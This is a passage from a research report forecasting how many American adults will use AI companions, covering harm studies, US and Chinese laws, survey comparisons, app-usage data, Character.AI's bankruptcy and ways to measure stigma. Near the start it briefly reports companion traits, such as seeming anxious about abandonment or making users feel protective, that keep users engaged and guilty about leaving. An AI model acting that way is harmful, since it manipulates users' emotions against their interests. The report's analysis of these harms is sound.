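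Research on harm is at an early stage. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Besides product closures, they examine three traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, companions that seem anxious about being abandoned, and companions that make users feel protective. They discuss fourteen others more briefly. They call their causal claims speculative and offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

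One example is a Replika user who could hardly bear to talk to the chatbot after realising that its existence depended on their conversations. Other users have felt guilty about deleting their accounts. Traits like these could keep existing users for longer while damaging the product's reputation with everyone else. The share of people who have ever used an AI companion would reflect only the resulting loss of new users, not the longer use by existing ones.

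It is uncertain how many people would avoid trying AI companions because they fear harm. In 2015, most Americans who had never dated online thought it was unusually dangerous, yet recorded use doubled over the next four years. Adults may also see the teenage deaths as evidence of a danger to children, not to themselves. The lawsuits therefore lower the forecast slightly by frightening potential users, and may have a larger effect by making companies and legislators cautious.

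### Laws in the United States

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexual content.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For children, among other protections, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations must be off by default. A chatbot that forgets its user makes a poor companion, so most companies will probably check ages. They also have a reason to exclude minors,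 because doing so frees them from most of the other duties. Both laws define companion chatbots by what they can do, so they probably cover some general assistants.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and ten add protections for minors. None of the provisions it describes stops an adult from having an AI companion.

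New York went further on 28 October with a law that prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, including any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and ABC News reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot.

These laws will mostly reduce use among minors, who are outside the forecast until they turn 18. Over ten years, perhaps one in six adults will be replaced by someone who has newly turned 18. If the laws cut the share of these new adults who had tried a companion by 20 percentage points, and none of those deterred tried one later, the share of all adults who had ever used one would be about three points lower after a decade (20 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3). The actual drop should be smaller, because many would try one as adults.

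Age checks could also deter adults by reducing their privacy. Under SB 1119, most phone app users should notice little, because the phone's operating system will pass on their age bracket. If California adopts its proposed rules, people who use a web browser may have to scan their face or show identification. Someone who wants to keep a chatbot girlfriend secret may not want to do either.

### China's rules on human-like AI

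China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, or design a service to replace real social interaction. If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must remind them every two hours how long they have been talking. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment.

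These rules still allow adults to have AI partners, and the highest specified fine is about $30,000, so neither a ban nor the fines can explain why such large companies withdrew. Closing the feature was cheaper than making it comply. Huxiu points to the difficulty of supervising huge numbers of user-made characters inside an app that also had to work as an ordinary assistant. Companionship also earned little, and once developers excluded people who wanted sexual content, at most about 30% of the remaining users came back the next day.

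Demand did not disappear. The operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification, according to Sixth Tone. Kim (2026) reports in *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다* that Chinese AI apps had 577 million monthly users in July, 1.8% more than in June, and that people spent the most time on companion services. But the rules were in force for only half of July, and a monthly count includes anyone who opened an app once.

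Similar rules in the United States would lower the forecast considerably if they led companies to remove companionship from general assistants. There is little sign of such rules at the national level, where Congress has done little and President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI. For now, China's rules may even give Americans more choice, because many Chinese developers have turned to foreign markets.

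### Accepted machines that replace people

Society accepts many machines that replace human contact, which needs explaining if the human partner makes all the difference. Recordings take the place of musicians, cash machines of bank clerks, and chess programs of opponents. Some people who live alone leave the television on to hear voices. Many adults use vibrators. People adopted these things because they were cheap, convenient or pleasant, despite the missing human. An AI companion that is good enough company might spread for the same reasons.

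This is a strong argument that people will use AI companions, but a weaker one that using them will become accepted. Most of these machines replaced a service or a pastime, and using a cash machine doesn't reflect badly on anyone. Using an AI companion can be shameful because it seems to show that the user failed to find a human one. Vibrators are the best precedent, since they too once reflected badly on the user. But pornography also replaces a person, and it spread without losing its stigma. The argument also repeats the survivorship problem by choosing only machines that became accepted.

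The reply is most convincing for companions that supplement human company, as television does. An AI friend for a widow could become respectable long before an AI husband for a young man. To account for the missing human partner, a forecaster should therefore lower expected use only slightly and expected acceptance more.

### Weighing the differences

AI companions are similar enough to online dating to make the comparison reasonable. Overall, though, the differences suggest that more people will try AI companions than the history of online dating alone would imply, and that the stigma will fade more slowly than it did for online dating.

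| Difference from online dating | Effect on the forecast for ever-use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is the partner | Lowers it, because stigma should last longer | Weak: analogy with IVF |
| People in couples can use one too | Raises it | Weak: a few interviews |
| No marriages to vouch for it | Lowers it | Moderate for online dating, untested for AI |
| No need for other members | Raises it at first, may lower it later | Weak: a model with invented values |
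| General assistants reach people who never sought a companion | Raises it most | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often |
| Companies can change or withdraw companions | Lowers it slightly, or a lot if general assistants withdraw | Strong that it happens, weak on the loss of users |
| Deaths, lawsuits and other harms | Lowers it slightly | Strong that the lawsuits exist, weak on their effect |
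| American state laws | Lowers it slightly, mainly through minors | Strong on what the laws require, none yet on most effects |
| Rules like China's | Would lower it considerably if the United States copied them | Moderate: one country, a few months |

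## Counting the people who use AI companions

There is no official count of people who confide in chatbots, so estimates rely on surveys and company usage data. In recent surveys, the share ranges from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. The 10% threshold for niche adoption falls within that range, so a forecaster has to work out why the results differ before using any of them.

### What the surveys asked

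Pew Research Center has the largest random sample of American adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 people in February, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. They asked whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", then asked the 49% who said yes about particular purposes. Of all adults, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

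The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC got higher figures from a smaller random sample in July 2025. In their poll, 16% of adults had used AI for companionship, and 6% did so every day.

Elon University in North Carolina counted a much broader group in May 2026. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, used the opt-in panel of the polling firm YouGov, whose members volunteer to take surveys. They counted people as companion users if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes:

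- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- getting advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing their feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

By this definition, 27% of adults who use the internet were companion users.

The dating company Match surveyed only single people and asked only about romance. In its 2025 *Singles in America* survey, 16% of American singles said they had interacted with AI as a romantic companion.

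Surveys of young people produce the highest numbers. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Particle.news' *Majority of Teens Use AI Companion Chatbots Monthly* reports that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, citing data from Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's media use, and the British charity Internet Matters. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) covers a newer Common Sense survey, which asked about chatbots and companions together. Pew's latest survey of teenagers, published in February 2026, asked about emotional support and found a much lower share, 12%.

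| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults, random sample | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | The same people | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | US adults, random sample | Use AI for companionship | 16% ever, 6% daily |
| Elon, May 2026 | 4,031 US adults online, opt-in panel | Any of seven uses in six months | 27% |
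| Match, 2025 | US singles, online panel | Interacted with AI as a romantic companion | 16% |
| Gallup, published November 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, online | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Pew, published February 2026 | US teenagers aged 13–17 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense, via Particle.news | US teenagers | Ever tried an AI companion | 72% (52% at least monthly) |
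| Common Sense, spring 2026, via EconoTimes | US children aged 9–12, from a national sample of 1,211 aged 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot or companion | 49% |

### What counts as companionship

The count depends most on the definition used. The Elon survey shows how much, because it lists each purpose separately. Multiplying the share for each purpose by 27% converts it into a share of all adults online.

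| Use in the past six months | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of all adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| When lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Entertainment is the most common purpose by far, and someone who only asks ChatGPT for limericks qualifies. The published figures don't show how many people qualified through entertainment alone. But 38% of the group had asked for personal advice, so the share of adults online who did more than entertain themselves is between 10% and the full 27% in the group.

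Many of the people Elon counted would not call AI a companion. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, and only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. One wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one."

Even small changes in wording can affect survey results. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the same Elon survey, reports that 31% of these users considered their AI a friend when asked directly, nearly twice the share who chose "friend or confidante" from a list. When asked why they used AI, 20% ticked loneliness, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone." People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

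Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) avoids the entertainment problem by asking a narrower question and listing fun or entertainment as a separate purpose, which 25% of adults chose. That is almost as high as the figure for all seven of Elon's purposes combined, so the two surveys' findings about behaviour may differ much less than their headline figures suggest.

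Among young people, too, far more turn to AI when distressed than use it for companionship. The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed 5,560 students at 21 schools. EconoTimes reports that 57% had turned to AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but 12% used it for friendship or companionship. All the schools were enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so neither figure describes American students in general. The ratio between the figures is more informative because the same students gave both answers.

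### One try or a habit

A survey that asks "Have you ever used" an AI companion counts people who tried one once, while "do you use" suggests more regular use. In the Common Sense survey from spring 2026, 49% of children aged 9 to 12 had ever used a chatbot or companion, but only 18% of those children, or about 9% of the age group, used one on the day of the survey, and that figure includes use for homework help.

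Pew's question falls between current use and ever-use. Until 2026, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and it now asks whether they "ever use" one. Someone who confided in ChatGPT once in 2024 and never went back could truthfully answer no to the new question. Pew's 4% and 10% are therefore closer to current use, and ever-use, which the forecast is about, should be somewhat higher.

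The Elon survey also asked how much people would miss being able to talk to AI about personal matters. Of its companion users, 36% said they would not miss it at all and 24% said they would miss it a lot. The second group, about 6% of adults online, is better evidence of a lasting habit than the full 27% who use companions, although people are not always good at predicting what they would miss.

### Who answered

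Age makes a large difference in the United States. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) covers almost the same age groups as Elon's figures, so the two can be compared.

| Age | Companionship (Pew) | Emotional support or advice (Pew) | Fun or entertainment (Pew) | Any of seven uses (Elon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7% | 20% | 33% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 6% | 13% | 36% | 38% |
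| 50–64 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 1% | 2% | 7% | 14% |

Use of AI for companionship hardly falls between people's twenties and forties, but use for emotional support drops by about a third. Both are rare after 50. A survey limited to people in their teens and twenties will therefore show several times as much use as one that includes pensioners. This is one reason Gallup's 33% can't be used as a figure for American adults.

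AI use also varies by country. Gallup pooled data from 16 countries, and Gault reports that young people in the United States, Britain and Canada showed the least interest in AI. Only 20% of them used it daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, so the American share who used AI as a companion may be lower than 33%. In another international survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

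Gault's article describes Gallup's 33% both as having an AI companion and as using AI as a companion, which may not be the same thing. Having a companion suggests returning to a particular character, while using AI as a companion could mean one conversation on a bad night.

### How volunteer panels inflate rare behaviour

Another problem with opt-in panels is that many pay their members for each completed survey, so some people rush through the questions and a few invent an identity to qualify for more surveys. Answering yes is often the quickest way to stay eligible. These respondents disproportionately claim to be young, so estimates for young adults have the largest error.

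Pew tested the accuracy of online opt-in polls by asking panel members whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true figure must be close to zero.

False answers like these distort estimates of rare behaviour far more than estimates of common behaviour. Suppose 7% of people under 30 use chatbots for companionship, and 12% of a panel's members in that age group say yes to everything. The survey will show 0.88 × 7 + 12, or about 18%, more than double the true share. If the true share were 60%, the survey would show about 65%.

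False answers are a reason to distrust high figures for young people and romance, but they don't seem to explain most of the gap between Elon and Pew. If they did, the gap would be widest among people under 30. Yet Elon's 36% for that group is only three points above the share who told Pew they used chatbots for fun. The gap is widest among people over 65, where Elon's figure is twice Pew's. Part of that gap exists because Elon left out people who are not online, many of whom are old. The rest may come from Elon's longer list of purposes.

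Even so, surveys differ on how many people use chatbots at all. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% ever used a chatbot. Pew's figure had been rising by about a point a month since 2024, so growth explains perhaps three of the 16 points. If Elon's 27% for companion use were too high by the same proportion, the correct figure would be about 20%.

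### How many people do it every day

Another apparent gap between Elon and AP-NORC, on daily use, narrows when Elon's figure is converted to a share of adults online. Rainie and Husser found that 36% of their companion users used chatbots every day. Companion users were 27% of adults online, so about 10% of adults online were both companion users and daily chatbot users (27% × 36% = 9.7%). AP-NORC's figure for daily companionship is 6%.

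Elon's figure is higher partly because it counts entertainment and advice, and partly because the 36% refers to chatbot use for any purpose. A man who asks ChatGPT about work every morning and once asked it how to apologise to his sister would count as one of Elon's daily companion users, although he has never used AI for company. The 10% is therefore an upper limit on daily emotional use, even by Elon's definition.

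The estimate is much smaller if it counts only people who used a chatbot when lonely. Among companion users who were on a chatbot every day, 29% had done so in the past six months, which is 2.8% of adults online (9.7% × 0.29). Some of them may have done so only once. AP-NORC's 6% lies between the two estimates, as one would expect if people take "companionship" to cover more than relief from loneliness but less than everything on Elon's list.

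Pew's result is harder to reconcile with AP-NORC's. If 6% of adults used AI for companionship every day in July 2025, it is odd that only 4% said they ever did so seven months later, after chatbots had become more popular. Both organisations sampled at random, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The two estimates most likely differ because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked about companionship only if a person had already said they used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Someone who talks only to Replika or a smart speaker might have said no and skipped the rest, so Pew probably misses some real companions. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, so its respondents could count a voice assistant that keeps them company, and its estimate probably includes some devices that most people wouldn't call companions.

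Elon's results on narrower questions are closer to Pew's. About 5% of adults online had used AI when lonely, and about 5% described it as something like a friend or confidante. The two surveys had very different samples, but both suggest that around one adult in twenty uses AI for company in a fairly strict sense. AP-NORC's 16% is better read as the share who have ever tried something they would call companionship.

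### What people talk to chatbots about

Surveys depend on people remembering and honestly reporting what they do, but companies can check what people type. OpenAI published the largest such study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort about a million messages from adult users by topic, so that no researcher had to read them. Only 1.9% of the messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play.

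Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, got a similar result. Its study *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional, a category that included counselling, coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

These percentages are much lower than the survey figures, but they measure the share of messages that are emotional, while the surveys estimate how many people have ever had an emotional conversation. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a month, and 200 of the 10,000 messages are emotional. The share of messages is 2% whether two people sent 100 each or 50 people sent four each, but the share of users is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second.

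OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with Pew's. About 20% of chatbot users told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. If one in ten of those users' messages were emotional, they would make up 2% of all messages. The studies do rule out companionship as the main use of general assistants.

Both studies probably underestimate the overall use of AI for companionship. Neither covers dedicated companion apps. Software that sorts messages by topic can also miss a relationship conducted through other subjects. When Ayrin's chatbot boyfriend quizzed her on anatomy, a classifier would probably have labelled the exchange as education. Anthropic noted that some long conversations began as counselling or coaching and turned into companionship. The data are also more than a year old.

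### Hours spent in companion apps

The use of AI companions looks very different when measured by time spent. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, publishes figures for companion apps and for dating and social discovery apps, which help people meet strangers. DatingNews quotes the US figures.

| Hours spent by Americans | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 580 million | 705 million | +22% |
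| Dating and social discovery apps | 330 million | 280 million | −15% |

People spent about two and a half times as many hours on companion apps as on dating apps in early 2026. Companion apps didn't necessarily have more users, since people stop using a dating app once they find a partner but can keep talking to a companion.

Total hours can be a misleading guide to the number of users. According to the surveys described earlier, about 5% of American adults, or 13 million people, were using dating sites or apps in January 2026. If they accounted for all 280 million hours, each spent roughly 14 minutes a day. The 705 million hours on companion apps can't be converted into a number of users without knowing how long the average user spends on them.

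| Average time per user | Users needed for 705 million hours in a quarter | As a share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes a day | 47 million | 17% |
| 1 hour a day | 8 million | 3% |
| 3 hours a day | 2.6 million | 1% |

The middle row fits other evidence best. In Pew's survey, 3% of adults said they had ever used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. The comparison is rough, because there are many other companion apps and some users are teenagers, but it suggests that a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the hours.

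Sensor Tower's category also leaves out most of the people in the surveys. Sensor Tower separates assistants such as ChatGPT from companion apps, and BusinessGhana's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025* gives Character.AI and PolyBuzz as examples of companion apps. Ayrin's hours with Leo would count as time in an assistant. But the category includes people who open Character.AI to write stories or play games. DatingNews reports that 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the past three months, but only a third of those, or 4% of the age group, said they wanted companionship.

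DatingNews probably mistook growth in all generative AI apps for growth in companion apps when it reported that worldwide time in companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, since American time in companion apps had grown by only 22%. Sensor Tower's own announcement, *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), gives the higher growth rate for all generative AI apps, where the company expected time spent to rise from 17.2 billion hours to 36 billion.

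EMARKETER reports that the time Americans spent in companion apps grew by 40% in 2025, while the time they spent in assistants grew by 411%. If AI companionship is spreading quickly, it is more likely to be spreading within general assistants, which Sensor Tower doesn't count in its companion category.

Dedicated apps still matter more by time than by number of users. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, estimates that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, or seven minutes a day. Sensor Tower's totals indicate that people worldwide spent about 41 billion hours on generative AI apps and websites in the first quarter of 2026. If emotional use made up 2% of that time, as OpenAI's share of messages would suggest, it came to about 820 million hours. Americans alone spent 705 million hours in companion apps. The comparison is crude because a share of messages may not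 match a share of time, but it shows how much companionship a survey of ChatGPT users could miss.

### Character.AI's users and its bankruptcy

People who think demand for AI companions is a bubble can point to Character.AI. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Google hired the founders back and paid a reported $2.7 billion, mostly to license the company's technology and buy out its investors. In 2025 Character.AI said it had about 20 million monthly users worldwide. That November it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after families sued over teenagers' deaths.

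Character.ai announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal and operational problems. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), it said that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to keep running, and adult users' data will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of people under 18 will not.

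The price is about 3% of the 2023 valuation. If the platform still had 20 million monthly users, the buyer offered about $1.60 for each. A low price is good evidence that companionship is hard to profit from. Every conversation costs money to generate, most users pay nothing, and the heaviest users cost the most. Buyers also have to allow for lawsuits and new laws.

A bankruptcy is much weaker evidence of how many people want the product. A company can have millions of loyal users and still lose money on each one. The time Americans spent in companion apps was still growing in early 2026, months after Character.AI had restricted teenagers. Most people who use AI for emotional purposes were never its customers. Only 8% of Elon's companion users had used Character.AI in the past six months, and 1% used it most, while 83% had used ChatGPT.

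The failure could still reduce future use if investors stop paying for free companions. Companies might charge more, show advertisements or close, and fewer curious people would try a product they had to pay for. General assistants are less exposed because they earn money from other uses.

### Best ranges for three kinds of use

The evidence supports separate estimates of how many American adults have ever used AI companions as of late 2026. These estimates are judgements based on surveys that measure different things, so the ends of each range are approximate.

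| Kind of use | Best range | Approximate number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Any emotional use, including support and personal advice | 10–20% | 27–54 million |
| Companionship, as users themselves describe it | 4–10% | 11–27 million |
| Romance | 2–6% | 5–16 million |

Any emotional use is the broadest of the three measures and the closest to the forecast's definition of an AI companion. Pew's 10% is a reasonable lower bound. Adding people who use chatbots for companionship but not for support could raise it to 14%, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and including people who tried it and stopped would raise it further. The upper bound is about 20%, which is Elon's 27% reduced to allow for its high count of AI users. Excluding people who only wanted entertainment would lower that figure again, so the middle of the range is more likely than the top. By this measure, the United States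 has probably already reached the 10% threshold.

The range for self-described companionship is 4% to 10%. The lower limit is Pew's figure, which Elon's figures for loneliness and friendship roughly support. The upper limit is 10% because Pew's questions leave out former users and probably some people who use only dedicated apps. It is well below AP-NORC's 16% because that figure is so far from Pew's and Elon's. Anyone who trusts AP-NORC's wording more than Pew's would have reason to set a higher upper limit.

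Estimates of romantic use are the least certain. Elon's 2% covers only the past six months. Match's 16% applies only to single people, who are about three in ten American adults, so it would amount to about 5% of all adults even if nobody with a partner had ever tried it. Both surveys used online panels, where false answers can easily double a figure this small. The figure of one in five adults for "intimate encounters" with chatbots is far higher, but it probably measures something broader than romance.

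## Measuring the stigma attached to AI companions

The number of people who confide in chatbots doesn't show how others view those who do. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,000 companion users 80 questions, including whether they told AI things they would not tell other people and how often talking to AI left them feeling judged. The center did not ask whether they were embarrassed by their use, whether they hid it, or what they expected others to think.

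Researchers can measure stigma by asking the public about it directly, having people judge a user from a description, or interviewing users about what they hide. They can also run a list experiment, which estimates how common something is without anyone having to admit to it. Most available figures come from direct questions, which are cheap and easy to repeat. But people may be too polite to express contempt to a pollster, and most polls about AI companions measure something else, such as views on harm, infidelity or personal taste.

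### Harm and contempt

The best recent poll of this kind is in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support with loneliness. Of these adults, 39% said hurt, 19% said help, 14% saw no effect either way, and 27% were not sure.

These answers are judgements about a product, not its users. Someone can believe that slot machines ruin gamblers and feel only sympathy for them, or laugh at a grown man for sleeping with a teddy bear while thinking the bear is harmless. The old belief that online daters were desperate was a judgement about users, so Pew's 39% shouldn't be compared with the 29% of internet users who held that belief in 2005. Belief that a product is harmful and contempt for its users could even move in opposite directions.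 News of a teenager's death might convince more people that chatbots are dangerous while making them kinder to users, whom they would now see as victims.

Pew's respondents also judged chatbots differently depending on the purpose. For stress, 29% said chatbots do more to hurt and 22% said they do more to help, a much smaller gap than for loneliness. People who simply looked down on anyone who confides in a chatbot would probably have answered both questions the same way.

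Adults under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, although they are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

| Age | Hurt | Help | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

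Young adults are more likely to have an opinion, but the last column, calculated from Pew's figures, shows that they are not unusually hostile. Among people who took a side, adults over 65 were the most negative, and adults under 30 were close to the national average of 67%.

This helps to explain why another survey seems to contradict Pew's. *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in Watchmen Daily Journal, describes research on nearly 10,000 people in six countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. Almost half of young adults thought AI romance would make people happier over the next decade, compared with only a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Pew's young adults were also about twice as likely as its over-65s to say that chatbots help lonely people. Young people can be more likely than older people to give both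 the favourable and the unfavourable answer because fewer of them are undecided.

Differences between ethnic groups are larger. On loneliness, 43% of White adults chose "hurt" and 16% chose "help", while 25% of Asian adults chose "hurt" and 37% chose "help". Pew surveyed Asian adults only in English. A national average is therefore a poor guide to the attitudes around some users. For example, a lonely student whose family and friends think chatbots are useful has less reason to expect disapproval than the average suggests.

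### Cheating and personal taste

Polls on whether AI romance is cheating give inconsistent results. iHeart's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (2025) reports that about half of 1,012 American adults surveyed by a counselling practice said it was. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* found that only 24% of Americans thought flirting with an AI was cheating. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since flirting is less serious than a romance.

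The counselling practice's sample is also doubtful. Of its respondents, 28.6% said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI, while better surveys support a figure of 2% to 6% of adults for romantic relationships. Either these respondents were very unlike the general public, or many of them took "intimate" to include a single explicit chat.

Talker Research found that younger Americans were more likely to call AI flirtation cheating. Among Generation Z (born from about 1997 to 2012), 36% considered getting romantic with AI a dealbreaker in a relationship. This fits Pew's finding that young adults have firmer opinions, and gives little support to the idea that stigma will disappear as younger generations replace older ones.

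However, calling something cheating is almost the opposite of calling it pathetic. A woman who accuses her husband of betraying her with a chatbot is treating the chatbot as a serious rival. The charge also applies only to people with partners, while the stereotype of desperation is mainly about single people. A society could come to see AI romance as a normal temptation, as it sees affairs between colleagues, and still condemn married people who give in to it.

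Personal unwillingness is an even poorer measure of stigma, because people can rule something out for themselves without looking down on those who do it, as most do with becoming a monk. YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025) found that 81% of 5,484 American adults surveyed in October 2025 ruled out ever having a romance with an AI chatbot. This result is more useful when compared with that of a companion question. YouGov's *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025) found that 61% ruled out a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, 20 points fewer than ruled out a romance. If disapproval of others follows the same pattern, people with an AI friend should face less of it than people with an AI lover.

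Open contempt is easier to find where people can write freely. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, a study of YouTube comments, describes people calling users of AI companions delusional or creepy. It treats these labels as a way of deciding whose love counts as legitimate. Several commenters said human relationships are often dishonest and asked why they should be the standard.

Comments show which insults a pollster should ask about, but they can't show how common an attitude is, because people who feel strongly write more comments. Calling someone desperate is different from calling them deluded, so a poll that asked only whether companion users are desperate would miss people who think those users are deluded.

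### Judging a described person

An experiment can detect contempt that people would not express in a poll. Suppose half the participants read that Daniel, a 34-year-old accountant, spends most evenings texting his girlfriend, who lives abroad. The other half read the same description, except that the girlfriend is a chatbot. Everyone then rates how likeable and competent Daniel seems. Because participants are assigned to a version at random, a reliable difference between the average ratings must come from the chatbot. Participants are never asked what they think of companion users in general, and they don't know that another version exists.

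Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If Daniel's average likeability rating is 5.0 with a human girlfriend and 4.4 with a chatbot, and the standard deviation is 1.2, the effect size is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, an experiment needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people for each version. That is 63 people for an effect of 0.5 but about 390 for an effect of 0.2, so a small experiment that finds no effect does not show that there is no stigma.

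Experiments on AI use at work suggest how people might judge users of AI companions. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a human colleague, or no help. Participants rated the employees who used AI as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the others. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 405 people, enough to detect an effect size of 0.2. In an earlier part of the research, participants said they would be less likely to tell others about using AI, so people seem to expect these judgments.

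People also judge others more harshly for using AI on social tasks than for using it to write code or organise a schedule, according to research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett reported in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Everett says this is because using AI makes people think "you care less about the task". The same judgment may not apply to companionship, because a lonely man who talks to a chatbot isn't putting less care into something meant for another person, as he would be if he had AI write an apology.

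Both findings mean that the experiment with Daniel needs more versions. Some participants may mark him down for using AI for any purpose. To separate that penalty from the one for having an AI girlfriend, researchers could add two versions in which he practises Spanish online, one with a human tutor and one with a chatbot. If the chatbot lowers his rating by 0.2 points when he practises Spanish and by 0.6 when it is his girlfriend, then 0.4 points of the penalty are specific to romance.

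In *Understanding AI Stigma*, Goh, Yap and Hartanto (2026) developed a 12-item scale of stigma towards AI users through five studies with 1,426 people from the United States and Singapore. The items worked the same way in both countries, so researchers can compare scores between them. People who feared technology or were anxious about AI tended to score differently from others. The scale covers AI users in general, which makes it a useful control. A poll that asked only about "AI users" would mislead if general stigma faded while contempt for people with AI partners stayed the same.

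Another weakness of these experiments is that participants know almost nothing about Daniel except that he has a chatbot girlfriend, so that fact dominates their impression of him. Adding another version would not fix this. Real colleagues would also know whether he was funny or good at his job. Such experiments probably exaggerate how badly people treat a user they already know, though they may be a fair guide to first impressions, such as those from a dating profile.

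### What users hide

Interviews are the best source on anticipated stigma, because users can explain whom they have told and what they fear. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people whose romances with AI began when they were between 18 and 25. One said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would call you crazy. Another had watched videos mocking users and read comments saying that they turned to AI because nobody loved them. She began to internalise this stigma, doubting whether what she was doing was okay.

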